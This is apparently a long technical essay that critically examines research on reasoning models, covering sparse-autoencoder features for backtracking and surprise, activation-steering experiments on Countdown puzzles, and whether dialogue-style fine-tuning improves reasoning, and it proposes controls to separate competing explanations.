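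*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test by separating backtracking from the words that often signal it. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. Ordinary sparse autoencoders work on one token at a time, so Wang and colleagues trained another kind on average activity over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens, using the base model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. When they rewrote passages to remove the verbal cues but keep the change of plan, their backtracking feature still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. Their feature also mostly did not respond to passages that had the cues without the backtracking.

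Both sides can cite this result. A model's activity contains information about backtracking that survives a change of wording, as the strategy reading requires. But the usual tool for finding features apparently tends to detect the wording, so there is reason to doubt a label such as "backtracking" on a token-level feature. Wang and colleagues also studied a model as it read about changes of plan, which may not involve the same activity as changing its own plan.

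### A critic could still do the checking

Another objection is that the strategies are real but simulated personas may carry them out, as Kim and colleagues suggest for verification and backtracking. A chess player can check a move by going through a list of threats or by imagining what the opponent would play next. Both are verification, so a count of verifications wouldn't distinguish them. Finding a direction for backtracking therefore doesn't rule out a simulated critic.

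The objection is right about what the evidence excludes, but the strategy reading needs fewer assumptions. The search program checks its totals without representing any speakers, and the confidence direction alone can make an objection more or less likely. The simulated-speakers reading predicts activity specific to each speaker. Finding a backtracking direction is not enough to confirm this, because that direction may be active whenever the search goes wrong, regardless of who seems to be speaking.

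### When the phrase starts the check

The speech-pattern and strategy readings also complement each other. Suppose the model roughly represents 156 as suspicious. This representation makes "Wait" more likely, and writing "Wait" then helps start a comparison with the target that the representation alone might not have started.

*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as the state of a computation, meaning the information that the next step needs. The state need not describe everything that led to it. The word "Wait" can therefore be effective in directing what the model does next even if it poorly explains what led the model to write it.

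If researchers block the word "Wait", the mixed account predicts a result between those of the two readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "Wait" after 70% of its wrong totals, and that a check follows "Wait" 90% of the time and anything else 20% of the time. The model then checks 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of its wrong totals. If "Wait" is blocked and nothing replaces it, the rate falls to 20%. If "But" replaces "Wait" in half of those cases and works equally well, the rate is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2, or about 45%. With a full set of substitutes, the rate would hardly fall.

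Real models do seem to have substitutes for words like "Wait". *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "Wait" where the model gave it a low probability, often when it was about to reconfirm something already correct. Traces became shorter and performance held up, and other words could still introduce needed checks. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) blocked a list of reflection words, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and reports shorter reasoning with acceptable performance. So no single word is indispensable, but neither result shows that a model could manage without any cue at all.

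The word also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides its uses by whether they come before or after a sudden rise in the probability of the answer. Before the rise, "Wait" tends to introduce a new line of thought, while after it the word usually introduces a second look at something the model has already worked out. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found that the features that make "wait" more or less likely also lead to different continuations. Some prompt the model to start again, while others prompt it to recall a fact, express uncertainty or double-check. This suggests that the model's state before the word, and not the word alone, affects what follows.

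The mixed account also fits the Llama results of Ward and colleagues. The base model has the relevant internal signal but doesn't backtrack in response, so it learns to act on that signal in fine-tuning. The mixed account could also explain why Qwen eventually stopped commenting on its sums. A phrase may help a model start checking early in training, then become unnecessary once the attempts themselves are enough of a cue. This is a guess, since Gandhi and colleagues didn't test it.

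### What to expect from other wordings and a monologue

If the directions represent strategies, they should work however the reasoning is worded. Researchers could calculate a backtracking direction from traces full of "Wait" and apply it to a model that reasons in the style of the search log. The model should then abandon more attempts and write more lines like "UNDO 9 + 5", without becoming conversational. Researchers would have to count changes of approach, because counting "wait" would miss them. If the direction only added "Wait" to the log and left the search unchanged, it would represent the word rather than the strategy.

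The strategy reading also predicts that a monologue will do as well as a dialogue if it is equally exploratory. The monologue must contain the same attempts, checks and reversals in the same order, as the log and its English translation do, because one that goes straight to the answer would differ in strategy as well as in form. Kim and colleagues found that small models learned faster after fine-tuning on dialogues than on monologues, but this counts against the strategy reading only if the two sets of examples were equally exploratory. Under the mixed account, a dialogue may have a small advantage where its phrases are better at prompting checks, but a monologue with equally good cues should do just as well.

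## What steering a "surprise" feature does and does not show

Ward and colleagues built their steering direction from moments when a model backtracked, and Cheng and colleagues built theirs from a model's ratings of its own confidence. Kim and colleagues looked for a feature linked to conversation and steered with one that responds to words like "Oh!". Turning it up doubled the number of Countdown puzzles the model solved. The weights and the puzzles stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the feature affects performance. It is less clear whether the feature represents conversation, a style of writing, or something else that helps with arithmetic puzzles.

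### Choosing feature 30939

The experiment used the small Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activity at layer 15, about halfway through the network, into 32,768 features. The autoencoder learned these features from SlimPajama, a large general-purpose text dataset, not from reasoning traces.

For each feature, Kim and colleagues took about 50 passages from the collection in which the feature was most active. A small judging model rated each passage from 0, for a single person's thought, to 100, for a conversation or a response to someone. A feature's conversation ratio is the share of its passages that count as conversational. They kept features with a ratio above 50% that were active mostly within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they picked feature 30939, which another model had summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise,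 realization, or acknowledgment". They chose it because earlier researchers on human conversation treated expressions of surprise as a sign of shifting perspectives.

The feature's conversation ratio is 65.7%, which puts it in the 99th percentile. Roughly 300 features therefore score at least as high, and about a third of its passages were not conversational. The ratio is based on only about 50 passages, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

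The feature is active on 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,250. Kim and colleagues take this rarity as a sign that the feature captures a specific conversational phenomenon and not a general pattern of language. But a feature that only detected the word "Oh" would also be rare, and it would have a high conversation ratio because writers mostly use "Oh!" in dialogue.

### Turning the feature up and down

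The researchers steered the model at layer 15, changing its activity h to h + s · d, where d is the direction of feature 30939. They tried strengths s from −15 to +15 and dropped the two extremes because accuracy fell.

Steering acts at every token, including each digit and plus sign, while the feature is normally active at one token in thousands. So steering puts the model in a state that ordinary text would hardly ever produce, rather than just adding a few moments of surprise to an ordinary trace.

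Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles. At +10 it solved 54.8%, and at −10 it solved 23.8%. That is a gain of about 284 puzzles in one direction and a loss of about 34 in the other. (A judging model marked an answer as correct if its value matched the target. A short program could have checked this exactly, and could also have checked that each equation used only the given numbers.)

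The judge's counts of behaviours changed as well. The table gives the average change per trace compared with no steering.

| Behaviour | At +10 | At −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 |
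| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 |

Kim and colleagues adjusted the four conversational behaviours for trace length. They apparently didn't adjust the four cognitive behaviours, comparing raw counts on each puzzle instead. Steered traces are longer, which may partly explain why verification appears to rise more than question-answering.

The results at −10 fit poorly with the idea that disagreement produces the gain. Turning the feature down removed more conflicts, and more backtracking, than turning it up added, yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 points at −10 and rose by 27.7 at +10. Perhaps the conflicts that disappeared were mostly useless, or perhaps something else that changed at +10 produced most of the gain.

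### Longer traces and more attempts

Length is one candidate explanation. Kim and colleagues print the model's traces for a puzzle with the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77 and the target 75. The unsteered trace is a single short paragraph in which the model divides 54 by 2.5 and multiplies 52 by 1.5, although neither 2.5 nor 1.5 is available, and ends with a wrong equation. The trace contains no "Wait" and hardly resembles a reasoning model's work.

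The trace at +10 begins "Okay, so I have this problem" and is so long that the researchers cut out its middle. The model rejects several ideas because they need a number it wasn't given, and eventually finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. It then checks the sum and confirms that it has used each number once.

This looks much like the style the model learned from DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples. Steering may therefore have switched the model from short, summary-like answers to the long reasoning it had learned from R1. In those examples, an informal first-person style and a patient search nearly always appeared together, so steering towards one could easily produce the other too. A single set of printed traces is weak evidence for this, and the researchers presumably chose it to make the contrast vivid. But the traces do suggest that the unsteered score of 27.1% may understate what the model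 can do when it reasons in its usual manner.

Countdown also rewards persistence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new attempt at a puzzle has a 5% chance of success and that the model recognises a solution when it finds one. The chance of solving the puzzle in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 27% for six attempts and 54% for fifteen. An increase in the number of attempts could thus reproduce the whole effect, even if no attempt were any better than before. The researchers adjusted their counts of conversational behaviour for length, but the headline accuracy figures have no such adjustment. A useful comparison would give the unsteered model the same number of attempts, for example by making it continue whenever it stops early.

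### Direct and indirect paths

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain comes through the four cognitive behaviours, using the same type of mediation analysis as for the large models, with steering from 0 to +10 as the cause. The indirect effect through cognitive behaviours was 0.066 (95% CI 0.046 to 0.086), and the remaining direct effect was 0.228 (0.183 to 0.273). If these are shares of accuracy, cognitive behaviours account for 6.6 percentage points of the gain and the direct effect for 22.8.

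The two paths add up to 0.294, slightly more than the observed gain of 0.277. The chart's caption lists verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining as the routes, but not backtracking, so the sum may leave out a small negative path through backtracking. It would be odd if backtracking did not help, since it is the behaviour most like "Wait, that can't be right".

As in the earlier analysis, the direct effect is only the part that the listed mediators don't explain. Kim and colleagues suggest that it reflects more effective exploration of possible solutions, which could well be true, but it could equally include more attempts, more careful arithmetic, or fewer equations with numbers that the puzzle doesn't supply. They don't list conversational behaviours among the mediators, so the analysis doesn't show that conversation accounts for the direct effect.

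The smaller path is also uncertain, because the researchers controlled the steering but not how often the model checked its work. In Countdown, a search usually stops when it succeeds, so a failed trace tends to contain more failed checks than a successful one. This makes checking look less useful than it is. Verification could therefore contribute more than 0.066, which would fit the strategy reading better than the printed figures do.

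### Random features as a comparison

Adding any large vector to a model's activity can change its behaviour, so Kim and colleagues compared feature 30939 with random features. They drew 300 "conversational" features and 300 "non-conversational" ones and had the model attempt 16 random puzzles with each feature. They always steered at twice the largest activation observed for that feature in ordinary text.

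Steering feature 30939 improved accuracy much more than steering features from either group did on average. This rules out the simplest objection, that steering any feature this way would have doubled the score. The conversational group also outperformed the non-conversational group by 4.17 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 6.8). The researchers conclude that "conversational dynamics, rather than arbitrary perturbations to model activations" drive the improvement.

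The 4.17 points are a weak basis for that conclusion. They amount to about 15% of the gain from feature 30939, so most of that feature's effect comes from something that conversational features in general lack. Any feature with an above-average conversation ratio qualified for the group, so strongly conversational features might plausibly have done better. The researchers could test this by checking whether accuracy rises with the conversation ratio.

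Conversational features also had to be active near the start of a sentence, while non-conversational features could be active anywhere. The start of a sentence is where the next step in a trace begins, with words such as "So", "First", "Alternatively" or "Wait". A feature that is active there may influence the choice of step, even if it has nothing to do with conversation. A feature that responds to chemical names or closing brackets is much less likely to do so. To isolate the effect of conversation, the non-conversational features would also need to be active near the start of a sentence.

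It is also unclear whether the conversational features helped or only did less damage than the others. The text gives the difference between the groups but not how each compares with the unsteered model. Steering this strongly can do harm, and a feature that responds to legal citations may disrupt arithmetic more than one that responds to "Well".

Sixteen puzzles are too few to judge any single feature. If steering a feature had no effect, the model's true accuracy would stay at about 27%, but its score on 16 puzzles would often fall anywhere from 5% to 50% by chance. Out of 300 such features, about four would seem to match feature 30939 because the model happened to solve at least nine puzzles. The group averages are more reliable, since each rests on 4,800 attempts. But this design can't show whether feature 30939 is unique or whether dozens of others, conversational or not, would do just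 as well on all 1,024 puzzles.

### Counting active features

Kim and colleagues then asked whether steering makes the model draw on more varied personalities and expertise. A judging model scored every feature's label for relevance to personality and to expertise. It found 5,455 personality-related features and 15,436 expertise-related ones.

For each trace they calculated coverage, the number of different features in a category that became active at least once. They also calculated entropy, which measures how evenly the activity is spread:

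H = −Σ p_f · log p_f

where p_f is feature f's share of the activity in its category. If four features are equally active, H is log 4, or about 1.39. If one of them has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, H is about 0.17. (The printed formula uses raw token counts in place of shares, which would give negative values that grow in size with the length of the trace. Presumably the researchers converted the counts first.)

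At +10, the traces activated about 316 more personality-related features and the 391 extra expertise-related features mentioned earlier. Entropy rose by 0.262 for personality features and 0.096 for expertise features. The researchers interpret this as a wider range of perspectives inside the model.

However, the two categories are very broad, together containing 20,891 features, or 64% of the dictionary. If coverage of the other 11,877 features rose by a similar proportion, the text would simply have become more varied in general. The main text and methods report coverage only for the personality and expertise categories.

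The rise in coverage is 5.8% of all personality-related features but only 2.5% of expertise-related ones, so steering seems to have pulled the text towards personality-related features in particular. But the examples given are features for "informal expressions of confusion or frustration", for phrases about social interaction and community, and for emotional or sensational themes in stories. The first describes a tone and the others describe topics. None of them is a personality in the sense of a stable set of traits that distinguishes one speaker from another. Text from a single person who became chattier while doing a puzzle would also activate more of these features.

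The measurement may also contain an artefact. The researchers steered at layer 15 and read the features from layer 15 of the same model. If the steering was still active when they read the features, it would have raised some of them directly, because the autoencoder's features are not fully independent and a large push along one direction also registers on others. It is unclear from their description whether they turned the steering off first. Feeding the finished traces into the unsteered model would avoid this problem, and they did something similar when they compared R1's traces with those of other models.

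### Features that follow words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), Ma and colleagues explain why a feature may detect less than its label implies, and test whether this happens. They studied features that researchers had linked to reasoning, but the same problem applies to features linked to conversation.

Their theoretical argument starts from a simple model of the activity inside a network during reasoning:

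h = a · v₁ + b · g

Here v₁ is a single direction for a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The term g is spread across many other directions. It stands for what varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the way a problem breaks into steps. The autoencoder has to describe h with a list of weights z, and it pays a penalty λ for the total size of those weights:

minimise ‖h − Wz‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

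Ma and colleagues make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the columns of W already contain all the right directions. The best solution then reduces every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose that a and b are both 1 and that λ is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue has size 1, and the autoencoder records it as 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared size. If the rest of the activity is spread over four directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and about half of its squared size survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, so most fall below the cut-off and only about 1% of the squared size survives. The network may therefore contain a rich representation of changing one's mind even if the autoencoder captures little more than the cue "wait".

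This argument is simplified, and Ma and colleagues present it only to motivate their experiments. Real autoencoders learn their directions rather than being given them, and real reasoning is unlikely to vary equally in every direction.

For the experiments, they compared two collections of text containing worked reasoning with ordinary web text. They ranked each feature by the standardised difference in its activity:

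d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the 100 features with the largest d as candidates. They did this in 22 configurations, covering several model families, different layers and both reasoning collections.

They then found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text without reasoning. In some versions they put three tokens at the front, and in others they scattered them, replaced existing words or inserted short phrases. If a feature represented reasoning, stray words should hardly affect it. But in the configurations used for the main experiments, insertion significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates.

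That range includes small effects, since Ma and colleagues counted any standardised rise of at least 0.2. They also took the best result from all their ways of inserting tokens, which makes a rise easier to find. With a threshold of 0.8, conventionally a large effect, the range is 23% to 66%. For the distilled Llama model that Kim and colleagues steered, the figures are 46% of candidates on one collection and 25% on the other. Gemma-2 models, reported in an appendix, were less sensitive to inserted words, with as few as 43% of candidates showing even a small effect.

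The remaining candidates might have responded to reasoning itself, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. It guessed what pattern a feature detects and wrote passages that had the pattern but no reasoning. Such a passage counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's peak activity. Gemini also paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most, keeping their meaning, and a paraphrase counted against the feature if activity fell below 5% of the peak. The model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

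None of the 248 features in this part of the main study passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", or to the formal tone of a textbook. The test is strict, though, and a model with ten rounds to search for counterexamples will probably find some for most features. The result would have been more informative if the researchers had also shown a feature that passes. They acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case we would expect each one to fail on its own.

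Their steering experiment was small. They turned up the top three candidates in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, one at a time, and measured accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates some of them. On the science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On the mathematics problems, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of the features and stayed the same for the third. They steered at twice each feature's largest activation, much as Kim and colleagues did in their comparison, so quite possibly many of the random features in that comparison reduced accuracy.

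Ma and colleagues did not test feature 30939. They examined the same distilled model, but at layer 19 and with a different autoencoder, trained on chats and reasoning traces. They also chose features that separate reasoning from other text, while Kim and colleagues looked for features that separate conversation from solitary thought. Kim and colleagues describe feature 30939 as a discourse marker, not a representation of reasoning, so their own description already ties it closely to wording.

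The criticism still applies to what the label adds. "Oh!" is a stable cue that tends to accompany one person reacting to another, but such reactions vary much more than the cue does. By the argument above, an autoencoder would retain the cue far more easily than the reaction. The same tests would be simple to run on feature 30939. Researchers could insert "Oh!" into a passage from an instruction manual and see whether the feature becomes active. They could also reword an exchange to keep the surprise without the interjection, as in "I had no idea you two had met", and see whether the feature stops being active.

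The gain on Countdown would still be real even if the feature detected only a word. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature for a cue can make a model write the cue more often, which can change the text that follows.

### How each reading explains the gain

On the simulated-speakers reading, the direction represents the state of someone responding to another person. Turning it up adds a respondent to the trace who reacts to each proposal and objects to bad ones. This reading predicts the increase in all four conversational behaviours, but it does not predict that pushing in the same direction at every token should work. If a model kept separate states for the proposer and the doubter, a constant push towards one should make the two less distinct.

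On the speech-pattern reading, steering makes an informal style more likely, and this style leads to corrections because it did so in R1's traces. The simplest version of this reading, in which the feature just produces the word "Oh", fits the printed trace poorly, because that trace contains "Wait" nine times and "Oh" only once. Steering must therefore affect a wider family of expressions. This is not surprising, since the distilled model learned those expressions together by imitation, but it also means that the same steering might do nothing in a model with a different training history.

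The strategy reading explains surprise differently. People are surprised when something does not match what they expected, and a wrong total in Countdown is such a mismatch. The surprise direction might overlap with an internal signal that a result is wrong or that the search is not finished. If so, a constant push along it would make the model slower to accept an answer, so it would keep searching and checking. This would explain why verification shows the largest rise in the table, and it would fit the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a push away from confidence makes "Wait" more likely.

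Researchers could easily test this account by measuring the angle between feature 30939 and the directions for backtracking and low confidence, calculated at the same layer of the same model. If the angle with either direction were small, the "surprise" feature would largely duplicate that direction. If both angles were close to 90 degrees, the strategy reading would need another explanation for the gain.

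### Controls that would separate them

The most direct control would be to insert "Oh!", "Wait" and "Okay, so" into the model's traces without steering the model, about as often and in the same places as they occur under steering. If accuracy rose by close to 28 points, the words alone would be enough to produce the gain, which would support the speech-pattern reading. The reverse experiment would keep the steering but block those words and their usual substitutes. Any remaining gain would have to come from a change in the model's state that doesn't need conversational wording.

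Another control would separate surprise from conversation, which feature 30939 combines. Features could come from four types of passage, illustrated here with invented sentences:

| | Surprise | No surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "Oh! I thought you'd left." | "Thanks, see you on Monday." |
| Solitary text | "To my astonishment, the liquid turned green." | "I left the liquid overnight." |

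If the simulated-speakers reading is right, features from both kinds of conversation should help, because both involve another person. If the strategy reading is right, a surprise feature should help even when it comes from a laboratory notebook. If the speech-pattern reading is right, the gain should depend on which words each feature makes more common, whatever its source. All the features would need to be active at the same place in the sentence, and researchers would have to test each one on the full set of puzzles at the same steering strength.

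Researchers could also test these readings by applying the push for only a token or two, just after the model writes a total. If the direction carries a signal about errors, the model should start to doubt correct totals as well as wrong ones. If it brings in a second speaker, the same critical voice should return later in the trace. If it only selects a style, the next sentence should become chattier, and any further effect should depend on the words in that sentence.

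Finally, the experiment needs a model that did not learn to reason from R1's examples. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which almost never writes "wait", would be a good candidate. Feature 30939 belongs to a different model, so researchers would have to use the same selection procedure to find a matching feature. If turning that feature up improved accuracy while the traces stayed free of conversational phrases, the benefit could not depend on those phrases. If it made the traces more conversational but did not change accuracy, the gain in the distilled model would seem to come from what that model had copied.

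## Whether the conversational form itself improves reasoning

Steering changes how a finished model writes, so it can't show whether conversation helps a model learn to reason. Kim and colleagues tested this with two training experiments. In the first, they rewarded a small model for correct answers and measured whether its traces became more conversational. In the second, they taught copies of a model to write either dialogues or monologues, trained them all with the same reinforcement learning, and compared how quickly they improved. The second experiment is the best evidence in their paper that conversation helps, but its dialogues and monologues probably differed in more than form.

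### Training for accuracy alone

The researchers started from Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with about 3 billion weights, and trained it on Countdown for 250 steps. Each attempt earned the reward

R = 0.9 · accuracy + 0.1 · format

where both terms are either 0 or 1. The format term required the model to put its working and a single final equation between the right markers. A neatly presented wrong answer therefore earned 0.1, and a neatly presented right one earned 1. With 128 puzzles per step and four attempts at each, the model made about 128,000 attempts in all. Nothing in the reward referred to conversation.

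On 1,024 puzzles kept out of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. (For the same model and number of steps, Kim and colleagues also report a final reward of 0.5665. If nearly all answers had the right format, that implies an accuracy of (0.5665 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 52%. The two figures may come from different runs or different puzzles.)

Conversational behaviours also increased, starting with question-answering. Perspective shifts and conflicts then rose together. Perspective shifts began to fall after about step 160, which the researchers attribute to the model reaching answers with fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation barely rose, which they take as a sign that the approaches compete instead of combining.

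A simpler explanation is that the model tried more sums. As the annotated trace showed, the judge can count one failed sum as a question-answer pair, a perspective shift, a conflict and a verification. A model that lists eight failed sums instead of two will score higher on all four. Its reconciliation score will stay low, because there is nothing to reconcile between two wrong totals. This would also explain why verification rose along with question-answering.

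That annotated trace comes from step 120, and Kim and colleagues use it to show that two personas have emerged, one who tries sums and one who reflects on whether the puzzle can be solved. The model has to make 14 from 3, 44, 56 and 66. Its eight attempts use only addition and subtraction, and they cover only four different sums, because three attempts reorder one sum that totals 37 and another three reorder one that totals 163 (which the model once miscalculates as 164). The reflective persona then concludes that the puzzle "might be impossible with the given numbers", although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14.

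The failed trace shows that a trace can score well for perspective shifts while hardly exploring. It doesn't show that the conversational style was useless in general, because it is only one trace and the model was still improving at that point. The experiment as a whole shows that rewarding accuracy can make behaviours like these more common. To find out whether they contributed to the accuracy, the researchers would have had to change them directly.

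### Dialogues against monologues

The second experiment does this by changing what the model has learned before reinforcement learning starts. Kim and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, to write 3,600 dialogues about Countdown puzzles, with two, three or four speakers. Each dialogue began with short descriptions of the speakers' personalities and expertise. They chose 600 dialogues that reached a correct solution, and used 500 for training and 100 for validation. The larger model also wrote correct single-voice solutions to the same 600 problems.

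The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-2.5-3B on the dialogues and another on the monologues, going through the examples five times. They then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning as before, and repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
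| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

The Qwen model without fine-tuning was at about 6% at step 40, estimated from a chart. Fine-tuning on monologues therefore added about 22 points at that stage, and using dialogues instead added another 10. Most of the head start came from seeing worked solutions of either kind. The news site VentureBeat reports that training on monologues did worse than reinforcement learning alone, but this contradicts the chart's caption, which describes the model without fine-tuning as learning more slowly.

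Training on dialogues rather than monologues seems mainly to have helped Qwen improve faster. Kim and colleagues write in their main text that models trained on dialogues improve faster and also reach a higher final accuracy, but in the caption to the same results they write that the two conditions eventually converge. The caption is nearly right for Qwen, whose two copies end up close together. It is hard to reconcile with the main text's description of Llama, which plateaus at around 18% after training on monologues.

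Chance in the choice of test puzzles can't explain a gap of 10 points on 1,024 puzzles, because the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. But reinforcement learning results can also vary with the random seed, and the comparison appears to rest on one run per condition. Similar results in two different models make an accident less likely, though several runs per condition would be better evidence.

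Backtracking, rather than conversation, could plausibly explain Llama's larger gain. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, examples of backtracking were enough to improve the same Llama model greatly, while Qwen already backtracked without them. If the dialogues contained more backtracking than the monologues, they should have helped Llama more than Qwen, as they did.

### What else differed between the two sets

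The two sets shared their problems and their correct final answers, and Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement. That follows only if the solutions also contained similar reasoning, which the instructions to the larger model make unlikely. For monologues, the researchers asked only for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. For dialogues, they asked for a realistic back-and-forth, told the speakers not to be too polite, and noted that disagreements can help, which invited the model to find fault with its own work.

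Choosing only correct solutions could have widened the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt at a puzzle succeeds 20% of the time. If a writer stops after one attempt, none of their correct solutions contain a failed attempt. A writer who makes up to five attempts succeeds 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time, and 70% of those correct solutions include at least one failure and recovery. If dialogues tended to continue longer than monologues, the researchers would have been comparing dialogues that showed recovery with monologues that showed early success.

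The short Countdown pair in the methods section fits this description. The puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. In the dialogue, the speakers calculate 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 × 4 = 20, then notice that they need 32. One says "Wait, let me recalculate", and the correct equation follows immediately, without the steps that led to it, so the example is probably abridged. The monologue goes straight from 5 to 8 to 32 and then checks the result. Both contain a check, but only the dialogue contains a failed attempt.

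The supplement prints three fuller pairs of dialogue and monologue, which are less one-sided. None is a Countdown puzzle, although the methods section describes the training dialogues as being about Countdown. The first pair concerns two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. In the dialogue, one speaker wrongly rules out the factors 2 and 7, the other objects, and the first concedes the mistake. The monologue correctly accepts both pairs of factors. In the second dialogue, about assigning outfits to fashion models, and the third, about people swapping coloured balls, the speakers agree throughout, with replies that open with words like "Exactly" and "Good idea", and make no mistakes.

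So a dialogue doesn't always include exploration or correction. When a problem is easy enough for the larger model to solve on the first try, the dialogue may just divide a straightforward solution among several speakers. Countdown would presumably produce more failed attempts than counting outfits does. The three pairs are too few to show how many of the 500 training examples only divided up a solution in this way.

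The dialogues in all three pairs are also longer. By a rough count, the monologue about coloured balls has 75 words of reasoning and the dialogue has 170, not counting nearly 100 more about the speakers' characters. A model that learns from longer examples trains on more text and may learn to write more itself, which would give it more room to attempt a problem. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response in reinforcement learning reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

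For Llama, Kim and colleagues joined the speakers' contributions into a single block of reasoning, which they say kept the lengths comparable between conditions. This apparently removed the separate marker for each speaker's turn, yet Llama gained the most from dialogue. Clearly labelled speakers therefore don't seem essential, although the wording could still have shown where one speaker stopped and another began.

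### Transfer to political claims

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a different task. They fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and then trained them by reinforcement learning to judge political claims. The data were 23,299 statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers reduced these ratings to true, half true and false. Models fine-tuned on the dialogues improved faster early in training than models that were not.

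This is a surprising transfer from arithmetic to politics, but the experiment had no monologue condition. Its chart labels the comparison model "single-voice", but that model had no fine-tuning. On Countdown, monologues alone gave Qwen most of its early advantage, so they might have produced the same transfer. A base model has to learn to write some working, stop, and put an answer in the right place, and examples in either form can teach that.

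It is also unclear how much reasoning the task requires. A small model that can't look anything up has to judge a claim from what it remembers and how the claim sounds. A model that learns faster could be using that memory better, or just discovering sooner which kinds of claim PolitiFact tends to rate as false.

### Dialogues that end in a wrong answer

James Evans told VentureBeat that the team had also trained a model on conversations that led to the wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, he said, it performed "just as well" as one trained on conversations that led to the right answer. He concluded that the habit of exploring solutions mattered most. The result would show that the models weren't simply learning from correct solutions.

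The closest thing to a primary source is an abstract on Google Research's website, in which Kim and colleagues write that conversational examples speed up learning "even when dialogues lead to incorrect solutions". They give no figures, and they compare training on these dialogues with "answer-only training", not with training on correct dialogues. The abstract therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Evans made in the interview.

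The full paper from January 2026 describes three conditions: no fine-tuning, correct dialogues and correct monologues. In the supplement, the researchers label the dialogue condition in the political experiment "Conversation → Correct", which suggests that a matching condition with incorrect dialogues once existed. In the abstract on the ICML website, they mention neither wrong answers nor monologues, and claim only that conversational fine-tuning speeds up improvement over base models. They have not published a description of the experiment or its results, so the claim of equal performance rests on what one of them told a journalist.

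The claim is still plausible, since the models trained by Gandhi and colleagues and by Lippmann and Yang also learned from examples with wrong answers. But a Countdown dialogue that ends in failure usually contains several attempts and checks against the target. If it trains a model as well as a successful dialogue does, the benefit doesn't depend on correct answers. It could still come from either the conversation or the search, and Evans's own phrase, "exploring solutions", describes the search.

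VentureBeat goes further and advises companies to stop discarding messy engineering logs and chat threads, since they show problems being solved step by step. These experiments didn't test such records, though they may be useful training data. The experiments used synthetic dialogues and small models, and the main task was arithmetic.

### The comparison that is missing

Researchers would need four sets of examples instead of two to separate the effects of conversation and exploration. The table illustrates each set with an invented solution to the same puzzle, in which the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

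| | Direct solution | Failed attempt and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Monologue | 30 − 25 is 5. Adding 3 gives 8, and 8 × 4 is 32. | 30 − 25 is 5, and 5 × 4 is 20, which is 12 short. Adding the 3 before multiplying gives 8 × 4 = 32. |
| Dialogue | "30 − 25 is 5." "Add the 3, and that's 8." "Times 4 is 32." | "30 − 25 is 5, and 5 × 4 is 20." "That's 12 short. Add the 3 before you multiply." "Then 8 × 4 is 32." |

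Let D and M stand for the accuracy of models trained on dialogues and monologues, with a plus sign for examples that include correction and a minus sign for direct ones. In the extreme case, where every dialogue in the original experiment included correction and every monologue was direct, the measured difference was

D₊ − M₋ = (D₊ − M₊) + (M₊ − M₋)

The first bracket is the effect of conversation when both sets include correction, and the second is the effect of correction within monologues. For Qwen at step 40, the two add up to 10 points. Conversation might account for all 10 points or none of them. Its effect could even be negative, for example if conversation contributed −3 points and correction contributed 13. The real sets were presumably mixtures, which complicates the sum without making the two effects easier to separate.

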